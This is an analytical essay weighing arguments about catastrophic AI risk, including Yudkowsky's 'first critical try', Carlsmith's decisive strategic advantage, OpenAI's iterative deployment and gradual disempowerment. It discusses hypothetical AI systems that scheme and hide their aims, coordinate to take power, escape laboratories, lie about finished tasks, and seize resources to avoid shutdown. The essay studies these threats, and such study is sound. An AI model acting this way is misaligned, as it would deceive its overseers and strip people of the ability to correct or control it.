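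*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, whereas a terminal one kills them or permanently ruins their prospects. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss. An *existential risk* is both global and terminal, because the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently limit what it could become. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, though Bostrom adds that an endurable disaster can still be horrible.

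Bostrom argued that people learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and poisonous foods by trial and error because these things happened many times, but that nobody can learn from an existential disaster this way. He therefore called it "unworkable" to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. Instead, he argued, societies have to foresee such threats and accept the moral and economic costs of preventing them. In a footnote, he allowed that people have met milder versions of some existential risks. Small meteor impacts, for instance, help scientists estimate the probability of a large one. But he thought most of the serious risks had no precedent.

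Bostrom's list of existential risks included a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. In his example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This example shows a possible mistake but is not evidence that anyone will make it. His argument against trial and error is also conditional, since it explains how to treat an existential risk but leaves open whether AI poses one.

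Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on the best estimate they have. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk may be zero. The true risk of igniting the atmosphere was also zero, and the physicists were still right to do the calculations before the test.

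In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than wise policy, and he points out that they cannot put a ball back. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need material that is hard to produce, but nobody knew that before the physicists investigated.

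Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is well below extinction: the death of 15 per cent of the world's population would qualify, as would a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A society might recover from either, so the hypothesis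 could be true even if no failure were final.

Bostrom describes several vulnerabilities, and the closest to the fear about misaligned AI is a technology with a hidden risk, whose discoverers cause a catastrophe by accident. He illustrates it with two nuclear tests. Before the first, in 1945, physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they calculated a yield of about 6 megatons and were confident that it would not exceed 8. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the physicists made their error in the second calculation rather than the first. Castle Bravo shows that competent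 scientists can overlook something important when they create conditions that have never existed before, but we can't infer from two tests how often this happens.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to AI in his "List of Lethalities" of June 2022, and he and Soares developed it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The core of the argument has four premises:

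1. At some level of capability, an AI could permanently disempower people if it tried.
2. Every test before that point involves systems that do not have this option.
3. Success on those tests may not carry over to a system that does have it.
4. If such a system takes power, nobody will be able to repair the failure.

Developers therefore cannot align that system by trial and error. They have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the *first critical try*, the first time anyone runs an AI that could permanently disempower people if its aims were wrong.

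None of this makes alignment impossible. *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that if people had unlimited retries, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. In the same passage, he accepted that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but argued that once they run the powerful ones, they can no longer learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error.

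He explained the third premise with two comparisons in an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky 2026). Lending a man ten dollars does not show whether he would be honest with a billion. Even if his character stays the same, he can work out that ten dollars is not worth stealing. Likewise, the philosophers of a Greek city could not choose a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves, since the boy knows that adults are watching and can punish him. In both cases, the person's lack of power makes the test safe but also limits what it can show about how he would act with more power.

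Because the third premise uses the word "may", the argument shows only that running such a system would risk everything at unknown odds. A reader can accept all four premises and still think the odds are good. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To support it, they need further reasons to think that alignment is very hard and that success on weaker systems will almost certainly fail to carry over.

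### Space probes, reactors and computer security

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, three fields where engineers have found it hard to avoid disaster. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay examines two probes in detail to answer people who think testing or later repairs remove the difficulty.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had expected problems after launch, so they had built it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers on Earth sent an update to make the battery last longer. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and the engineers never regained contact. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning about the fourth premise, because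 a mistake can disable the mechanism for repairing mistakes, leaving engineers no better off than if they had never built it. One reader of the essay objected that more careful work on Earth would have prevented the error, so Viking 1 differs from a mission that fails for a reason nobody could have discovered beforehand.

The Mars Observer fits that second description better. NASA lost contact with the $813 million spacecraft after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve during the long flight, gathered in the feed lines in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience of earlier probes and understood the relevant physics very well, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months in a vacuum without gravity. This comparison supports the third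 premise, that even very good tests can differ from the real conditions in a way that matters.

Yudkowsky thinks that AI developers understand the inside of their systems much less well than Soviet engineers understood the Chernobyl reactor. Those engineers had a written theory, worked out from basic physics, of why the reactor would not explode, and the control room had handbooks. The design worked for years before one reactor blew up during a safety test. According to a reader who seems to know the Soviet industry, at least two people had described in classified reports how this type of reactor could explode in these circumstances. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive, so they told operators to keep the reactor away from the dangerous state, although the control room didn't display the number that would have shown how close it was. If this account is right, the disaster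 came less from ignorance than from an organisation that knew about a danger and relied on instructions to avoid it. That is hardly more reassuring, but it suggests that preventing such a disaster takes more than better science.

A program can run correctly for millions of ordinary users and still have a flaw that an attacker finds by deliberately searching for rare inputs the programmers never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison with computer security to argue that good behaviour in nearly every case is weak evidence of safety when something intelligent is looking for the exception. Narayanan and Kapoor take encouragement from the same field, where defenders used automatic tools to find flaws before attackers did. But security engineers have also learned a great deal from successful attacks, and after each one they could send out a corrected program, a kind of repair that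 was no longer possible for Viking 1.

The 2026 essay adds a military case. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts meant to prevent a sudden German victory. The line left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which French commanders expected to delay an invader for at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army got through faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses the defeat to answer people who say that AI will develop gradually and that there will be many chances to learn. The invasion was gradual too, with one battalion crossing the border after another, and France could lose many soldiers without losing the war. But once France knew where its defences were weak, it had no time to rebuild them.

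One reader pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt, and succeeded. A war is decisive for both sides, so decisiveness alone can't make either side likely to lose. Another reader asked whether an AI trying to seize power would face the same difficulty. It would, up to a point, but the first reader doubted that a failed attempt by an AI would lead people to prevent later ones permanently. If the first reader is right, people have to stop every attempt, because a single success by any AI would be enough.

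One reader used control theory to describe what these cases have in common. Controllers lose a system when it drifts off course faster than they can correct it. Viking 1 could no longer be corrected, nobody detected the vapour in the Mars Observer, and French commanders misjudged how fast the Germans would advance and how fast they themselves could respond. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to notice and correct AI's faults faster than the faults grow, while Yudkowsky expects the faults to grow faster.

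He also picked cases that failed. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes do get a complex technical project right the first time, as with the moon landing. They usually do so by working first in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real ones to justify confidence. The comparisons with engineering therefore can't settle the third premise on their own. They show that even experts can misjudge whether the conditions are similar enough, and can lose the whole project as a result. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that in every one of these disasters, people outside the project survived to find out what had gone wrong.

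### What makes a try critical

Carlsmith thinks the phrase "first critical try" can mislead, because on a loose definition almost anything qualifies. Having a single try is alarming only when failure is reasonably likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water assumes it contains no deadly poison. If she is wrong, she won't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about this because she is almost certainly right. The same goes for a small experiment near a supervolcano that might conceivably trigger an eruption and end the human race.

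The definition also has to separate critical tries from deadlines. A reader discussing Yudkowsky's essay considered an asteroid heading for Earth. If there is time to send a spacecraft to deflect it, observe the result and send another, people have more than one try, even though time is short. If the only defence is a shield close to Earth, nobody can find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives. That try is critical because failure would prevent any further attempt.

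For AI, Carlsmith ties the idea to a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. Until some AI has this advantage, people are safe from takeover because AI cannot manage it, but afterwards their safety depends on what AI chooses to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four versions of the advantage, according to how many agents it takes and whether they cooperate.

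| Kind of advantage | What could disempower people | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents that agree to act together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and deny them ways to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents that seek power separately within a short time | Very hard, because the agents need not communicate |
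| Long-term correlation | Several agents that seek power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Yudkowsky's argument best fits the case where one agent has a unilateral advantage, meaning that its decision settles the outcome. If that agent decides to take over, people get no second chance. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share a causal history and work towards the same results in the world. A million copies of one system could therefore have a unilateral advantage even if a single copy would be harmless. He thinks it is possible to prevent any agent from gaining this advantage, and that people should try.

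Preventing a coordination advantage is harder, partly because the measures that prevent a unilateral one may rely on AI. People may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. As people come to depend on these AIs, they exercise more and more of society's power through AI agents. If all the agents then joined forces, people might be unable to resist them. This too would leave people only one attempt, but it could happen only if many agents were able to communicate and decided to act together.

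Agents that don't communicate could still act at about the same time. Carlsmith suggests that a war or a natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or that the first to rebel might encourage the rest. People would then have little time to recover between failures. With a long-term correlation advantage, they would have more. If one agent escapes from a laboratory and a second escapes from another a few days later, the authorities may have to deal with both at once. If the second escapes six months later, they may have contained the first and closed the gap it used. Trial and error can work in that case, provided that people notice each escape and learn from it quickly enough. (Humans could also lose power gradually without any AI trying to take it.)

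Carlsmith adds that developers won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. There may not even be a definite moment, because successive systems could each have a slightly better chance of taking over. Passing the first critical try also wouldn't end the problem, because later systems could take over too. Suppose that developers run a series of systems, and that the *n*th has an independent probability *p*ₙ of taking over. The chance that none ever does is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) and so on. With a constant risk of 1 per cent, people have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred tries, and their chance approaches zero as the tries continue. Over an endless series, it stays above zero only if the risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A risk proportional to 1/*n*² does, but, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, one proportional to 1/*n* doesn't.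 The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic, because a well-aligned early system could help people with the later ones.

### How well the premises hold

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the first premise, since they think people can keep a capable system from gaining power. Carlsmith partly agrees, because he doesn't find it obvious that a single agent will ever be able to take over. But he thinks it likely that a group of agents will eventually be able to, if companies keep developing and deploying AI without interruption. The first premise therefore depends partly on human decisions, and people could make it false by keeping power from AI systems. A defender of the irreversibility view can reply that this is a strong reason to restrain development.

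The second premise is almost true by definition. If a system could disempower everyone, switching it on to see whether it would is a critical try, even if people call it a test. Testers might get round this by giving a weaker system false evidence that it could take over, and watching what it does. Yudkowsky's wording leaves room for this, because he says that a weaker AI will not expect to succeed "if it reasons correctly". But a more capable system should be better at recognising a staged opportunity, so the method will probably become less informative as systems become more dangerous.

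The third premise attracts the most serious criticism. Readers of the 2026 essay quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about alignment before it. Christiano accepted the first but rejected the second, because he expected experiments to teach developers a lot. Readers also quoted Sam Marks, who thought that AI systems might attempt deception before they were good at it, giving developers some chances to improve their methods. Carlsmith likewise expects that people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from those attempts. The break-in at Hugging Face was a serious failure, but people could still investigate it and restrain the agents responsible, which is some evidence that not every dangerous behaviour stays hidden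 until it is too late to respond.

AI companies have built plans on this hope. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, compares safeguards with the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can still catch and fix misalignment in early systems with broadly human-level abilities. Such a plan could work well for systems too weak to prevent the correction. To also protect people from a system with a decisive advantage, the safeguards have to catch the misalignment before that system acts.

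Yudkowsky's defenders answer Christiano by distinguishing between learning something and learning enough. One gave the example of a painter who asks whether she will sell enough pictures this month to pay her rent. Telling her that selling pictures brings in money doesn't answer her question. Yudkowsky says that NASA's earlier experience helped it get the Mars Observer as far as it did, but wasn't enough. The distinction is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mere existence of experiments refutes him, but it doesn't show that the experiments will be insufficient. Another reader pointed out that the disagreement is about how much learning carries over to the dangerous systems, and that the essay's arguments can't determine the amount.

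The third premise therefore holds only in its modest form, that success on weaker systems may not carry over. The strong form is unproven and hard to prove, because nobody can check directly whether lessons carry over to a system with a decisive advantage without running one. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a reading list on the book, includes a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Optimists can't check the last step either, but both sides can check the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if methods that align one generation of models repeatedly failed on the next, and weaker if methods kept working over a long run of generations.

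Another objection is that many AI systems could check one another, so that if one goes wrong, the others stop it and people get to try again. Yudkowsky answers that if the whole arrangement fails, everyone still dies. This is correct, but it shows only that the arrangement as a whole is one critical try. It gives no reason to expect failure, which he says he isn't arguing for in the essay. In Carlsmith's terms, the objection weakens the first premise for a single agent but not for a group. How much the checking helps depends on whether the systems doing it can conspire with the ones they check. People could make a successful conspiracy less likely by monitoring the channels between the systems, or by using AI that isn't an agent, or ordinary software whose behaviour they can verify, for some of the defence. Carlsmith doubts, though, that people could keep highly superintelligent systems from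 coordinating in settings humans don't understand.

A third group of critics points out that a failure might be partial. A misaligned system could cheat on its tasks or behave erratically without ever wanting power. One reader of the essay proposed that the crux is how likely a failed attempt at alignment is to produce a schemer, a system that hides its aims to seize power. If most failures produce something clumsier, they are survivable. Yudkowsky replies that a French general in 1929 could also have imagined mistakes that wouldn't lose the war. His reply supports the fourth premise as stated, which covers only the case where a system does take power. But the probability of that case matters a great deal, and the analogy doesn't show how likely it is. According to Carlsmith, scheming might not arise from the way developers train models. The first critical try could then be safe whatever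 they did, although proceeding without knowing this would still have been reckless.

Better tools for seeing inside AI systems would weaken the third and fourth premises more than any of these objections do. If researchers could read a system's plans reliably, they could stop a takeover before it began, turning a final failure into an ordinary one. A participant in the discussion of the 2026 essay placed much of their remaining hope in such tools. But the tools would have to keep working on systems far more capable than those researchers used to develop them, so a narrower form of the third premise applies to the tools too.

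### The call for a prohibition

If people cannot learn from a system's failure, they need good reason to trust the system before they run it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is milder. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably. Its early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun.

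These terms reverse the usual burden of proof. With most technologies, a government has to show that a product is dangerous before banning it, but here developers would first have to satisfy scientists and the public. Wildavsky would have recognised this as trial without error and objected to the loss of knowledge. The statement's supporters can answer that the prohibition covers one kind of system and permits experiments on weaker ones. But if the third premise is right, those experiments may not reveal how a superintelligence would behave, so it is unclear what evidence could produce the required consensus. Yudkowsky doesn't think mathematics could prove an AI safe. The most plausible basis for consensus is a much deeper understanding of how such systems work, comparable with what physicists know about reactors, and nobody can say how long that would take.

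One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that a ban also has to work the first time, since a secret programme that escaped the inspectors might produce the system the ban was meant to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Another reader preferred to pause at about human-level AI, where a serious mistake might produce a new criminal organisation or a competent computer virus but would probably leave people able to respond. Such mistakes would serve as warnings. This plan would need every major country, including China, to be willing and able to stop, and people would have to judge correctly which systems were still weak enough for them to survive a failure.

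Bostrom is wary of broad bans on technology. He calls giving up new technology altogether "exceedingly unpromising" because invention would have to stop nearly everywhere. If that happened, he thinks the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He sees more promise in narrow restrictions, such as allowing only a few closely monitored companies to synthesise DNA. He argues that protecting the world against every possible black ball would require far stronger policing and global government, including surveillance that most people would normally find intolerable. A ban on superintelligence would be much narrower than a ban on all new technology, but inspectors would still need access to computing centres in rival states.

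Critics of a prohibition most often complain that it would deprive people of great benefits, such as cures for diseases and much faster economic growth. Advocates usually reply that they want to postpone the benefits of superintelligence, not renounce them, and that people could keep using and improving less powerful AI in the meantime. The October 2025 statement acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Advocates also argue that a final failure would destroy the benefits along with everything else. Bostrom argued in 2002 that an existential disaster is even worse if we count the welfare of future generations, who would never exist.

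This reply is strongest if the delay is short and the danger large. It is weaker for people who are already ill, because a disease that a safe superintelligence would have cured could kill them during a ten-year prohibition. In Bostrom's classification, such a death is a terminal harm, though a personal one. The society that imposed the delay would survive, but it could never be sure which of these deaths it could have prevented.

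## Positions between the two

Many people in the dispute want neither a ten-year prohibition nor a policy of releasing AI systems and repairing their faults as they appear. Some think AI will stay a normal technology up to a certain level of ability. OpenAI hopes to replace one enormous test with many small ones. Other researchers expect no sudden disaster but fear that people could lose control gradually, over several decades, and never get it back. Some heads of AI companies now want to continue development more slowly.

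### Speed and reversibility

The adaptation view depends on AI's harms being repairable as well as gradual. People on both sides tend to use "gradual" as if it meant "repairable", because the view's best-known opponents mostly describe a failure that is both sudden and final. But a failure can be gradual without being repairable, or repairable without being gradual.

| | People can recover | People cannot recover |
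|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Employers spend years adopting a program that wrongly rejects older job applicants, until researchers notice and a court bans it | Over several decades a state automates its army, tax offices and civil service, until citizens have no means left of influencing it |
| Sudden | Trading programs react to one another and crash a stock market within minutes, and the exchange halts trading | One AI system seizes power in a few days, and nobody can switch it off |

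A slow failure gives people time, but time helps only if they notice the problem, agree on what to do and still have the means to do it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares slow failures with greenhouse gas emissions. Each emission seems minor, but together they can change the climate in ways people may be unable to undo. A stock market crash is much faster and more frightening, but the exchange can stop it. So the slow spread of electric power through factories is a reason to expect AI's effects to be slow, but not to think that people could reverse them.

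### Normal until strong AGI

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, held a workshop that Kapoor and a co-author of "AI 2027" attended. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of Kokotajlo's co-authors described their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, had brought them together and written the first draft.

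Their agreement depends on the term *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which they describe as something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems would learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people. They could do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

Both groups think AI is a normal technology before that point. If a program takes over one of an accountant's tasks, she can probably switch to another. If AI automates part of AI research, the parts that still need people will slow down the rest, so research will speed up but not dramatically. Companies will hand over work gradually, as they become convinced the systems are reliable.

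They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. By definition, it would be at least as good as people at learning new work, so it could take over an accountant's new tasks as easily as the old ones. In a footnote, Kokotajlo's group adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, if it matched the best people at most jobs long before it matched them at nearly all jobs.

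This concession is important because Narayanan and Kapoor name an event that would show their view had failed. They don't expect it to happen, because they think an AI's generality depends on its environment as well as its design. On their view, nobody will produce strong AGI in a laboratory by enlarging language models. Developers would need a long period of feedback from real use, which would slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, a few years later than their estimates that April.

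The two groups disagree surprisingly little about the near term, given how far apart their forecasts are. Both thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed. Both groups had allowed for this, so it doesn't favour either. They differ over what such scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could achieve superhuman scores on a coding benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo's group agrees there is a gap but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how soon AI could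 automate AI research.

They also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A system might get distracted by the website, fail to make the booking and then lie that it had succeeded.

Other parts of the agreement now look less accurate. The group expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, and did not expect it to be discovering new science independently by early 2029. Ten months later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that reasoning models could carry out research projects and were starting to push the boundaries of science. He has an interest in saying so, and he didn't claim that the models worked without people. But the attack on Hugging Face is also hard to reconcile with the description of AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool.

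Both groups base their shared policies on the view that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They conclude that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and should not give any current one autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems during training and at the end of it, and governments to hire enough experts to follow what the companies are doing. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers.

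They say governments should also watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement inside one company. Kokotajlo's group expects automated research to cause such rapid improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, but they all think it could be catastrophic if it happened in secret, because nobody outside the company could supervise it or coordinate a response.

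The two groups still disagree about what would keep people safe from strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but expect other controls to provide much of the protection. Kokotajlo's group agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it thinks developers must solve alignment for strong AGI. A government could satisfy both groups today but have to choose between them a few years later.

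Treating AI as normal up to a threshold is difficult because somebody has to see the threshold coming. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that the US government acts slowly even on measures that both parties support. If the government took strong AGI seriously only after a company had announced it, the audits and the expertise would arrive years late. The two groups say they are developing measurements that could show in advance which future is coming. Until they succeed, governments can adopt the shared policies but won't know when to stop treating AI as normal.

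### Releasing systems in order to learn from them

OpenAI plans to approach any such threshold in small steps. The company described this method in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and later called it *iterative deployment*. It releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, corrects the faults it finds, then releases a stronger one. Meanwhile, legislators, employers and the public get used to each system and can decide what they want while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI added that planning without trying things out is very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

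OpenAI said the purpose was to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It therefore shared Yudkowsky's fear of a single decisive attempt, but it hoped to divide that attempt into many smaller ones, whereas he wants governments to prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field thought the gravest risks were fictitious, and promised to act as if those risks were existential.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained the assumption behind the method. According to the document, the company's staff used to picture AGI as a single moment when their systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could only rehearse for such a jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. The company now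 sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing a system helps with safety. OpenAI noted that people's opinions of its decision to release ChatGPT depended on which kind of progress they expected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in a 2026 statement of principles, and TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* took its title from his words.

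Iterative deployment can prevent a final failure only if five conditions hold. Dangerous behaviour has to appear in weak, visible forms before it can do grave harm, an assumption this report calls the *continuity hypothesis*. What developers learn from a weaker system has to apply to the stronger one. They need enough time between systems to find and correct faults. They have to be willing to hold back a product if they learn something alarming about it. And the danger has to come from systems that people are already using and watching, since the public can't learn from a system that first does serious harm during training or testing.

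Continuous progress doesn't guarantee any of this. The water behind a dam can rise by a centimetre a day for a year, and the valley below stays dry until the water reaches the top. Whether the people in the valley get a warning depends on how the dam fails, and they can't learn that from the steady rise. In the same way, an AI's abilities could improve steadily while its opportunity to take control appeared quite suddenly.

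OpenAI acknowledges some of these conditions. In 2025 it warned that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In 2023 it said that even if the transition to AGI started slowly, it expected the final stages to happen fairly quickly. That would leave the least time for correction when the systems were most dangerous. OpenAI proposed that the leading developers coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. It might test a dangerous model only in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself. These precautions are sensible, but each reduces what the company can learn from public use.

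Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company's March 2025 account subtly tipped it towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard is reasonable for a product whose failures people can repair, but wrong for a system that might fail irreversibly, because the only incontrovertible evidence might be the failure itself.

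### Losing control a little at a time

Small steps offer less protection if no single step looks like a mistake. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes such a loss in two parts, which he calls a whimper and a bang.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, and Christiano thinks trial and error can't do it. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies for reaching a measurable goal, so he expects it to make institutions much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. A police force that has to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes, or it might suppress complaints and hide its own failures.

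For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, this would also become too difficult for people, who would leave it to AI systems that pursued further measurable goals. A country that stopped the process would fall behind the others economically and militarily. Because people would really be getting richer for a time, they could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, and they might never all agree that it had. Unlike Yudkowsky's society, which runs out of chances to correct its mistakes, Christiano's keeps making corrections, but its people gradually lose the ability to judge whether the corrections serve them.

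The "bang" in Christiano's account comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence would score well because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain it. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

In Christiano's account, these systems would at first mostly make themselves useful. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to prevent officials from shutting it down. People could recover from these failures, but as they came to rely on automation for more of the economy and government, they would eventually be unable to recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then start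 a chain of failures. Unlike an ordinary accident, this would leave people facing many sophisticated influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. Christiano also imagined a quieter version, in which generals issue an order one day and the automated army ignores it.

Christiano pointed out a problem with hoping to learn from smaller failures. Governments may not pay for expensive precautions until they get a clear warning, but if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once people had delegated work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they couldn't simply take it back, because they would have no other way to get it done and the AI systems could stop them from trying.

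In Kasirzadeh's account, no AI system needs to seek influence. In a decisive catastrophe, one system whose influence reaches everything causes the damage. In an accumulative one, many systems each damage part of society, and the damage in one part worsens the damage in others, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an invented world in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals can get into national networks through household devices. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. None of these harms would end civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people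 who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into wars. Although she calls this a gradual path, the collapse is sudden and only the ability to withstand it is lost gradually.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity recovered after earlier civilisations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This connection explains why a collapse could spread around the world, but not why the survivors would be unable to rebuild. Of the scenarios for gradual loss, hers gives the least reason to think the loss would be permanent.

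Her proposals are more persuasive. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe. She also recommends a network of bodies to watch for accumulating damage in different sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Narayanan and Kapoor could support such a network without believing the damage would ever become existential.

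Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, better explain why a slow loss might be permanent. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people. Citizens influence them openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because their work is necessary. About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for around 70 per cent of spending. Governments rely on workers' taxes, so they have reasons to educate workers and listen to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot.

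If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people lose the influence that came with it. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and states that insist on human officials and soldiers fall behind rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. AI could also produce most news, entertainment and companionship, and ideas that harm the people who hold them would no longer die out.

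The obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxed the profits of AI companies and paid every citizen an income, nobody would starve, but citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. They would have to trust it to keep paying. The companies would also have more money to influence the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but have little say over what happens, from a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems use them more profitably. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

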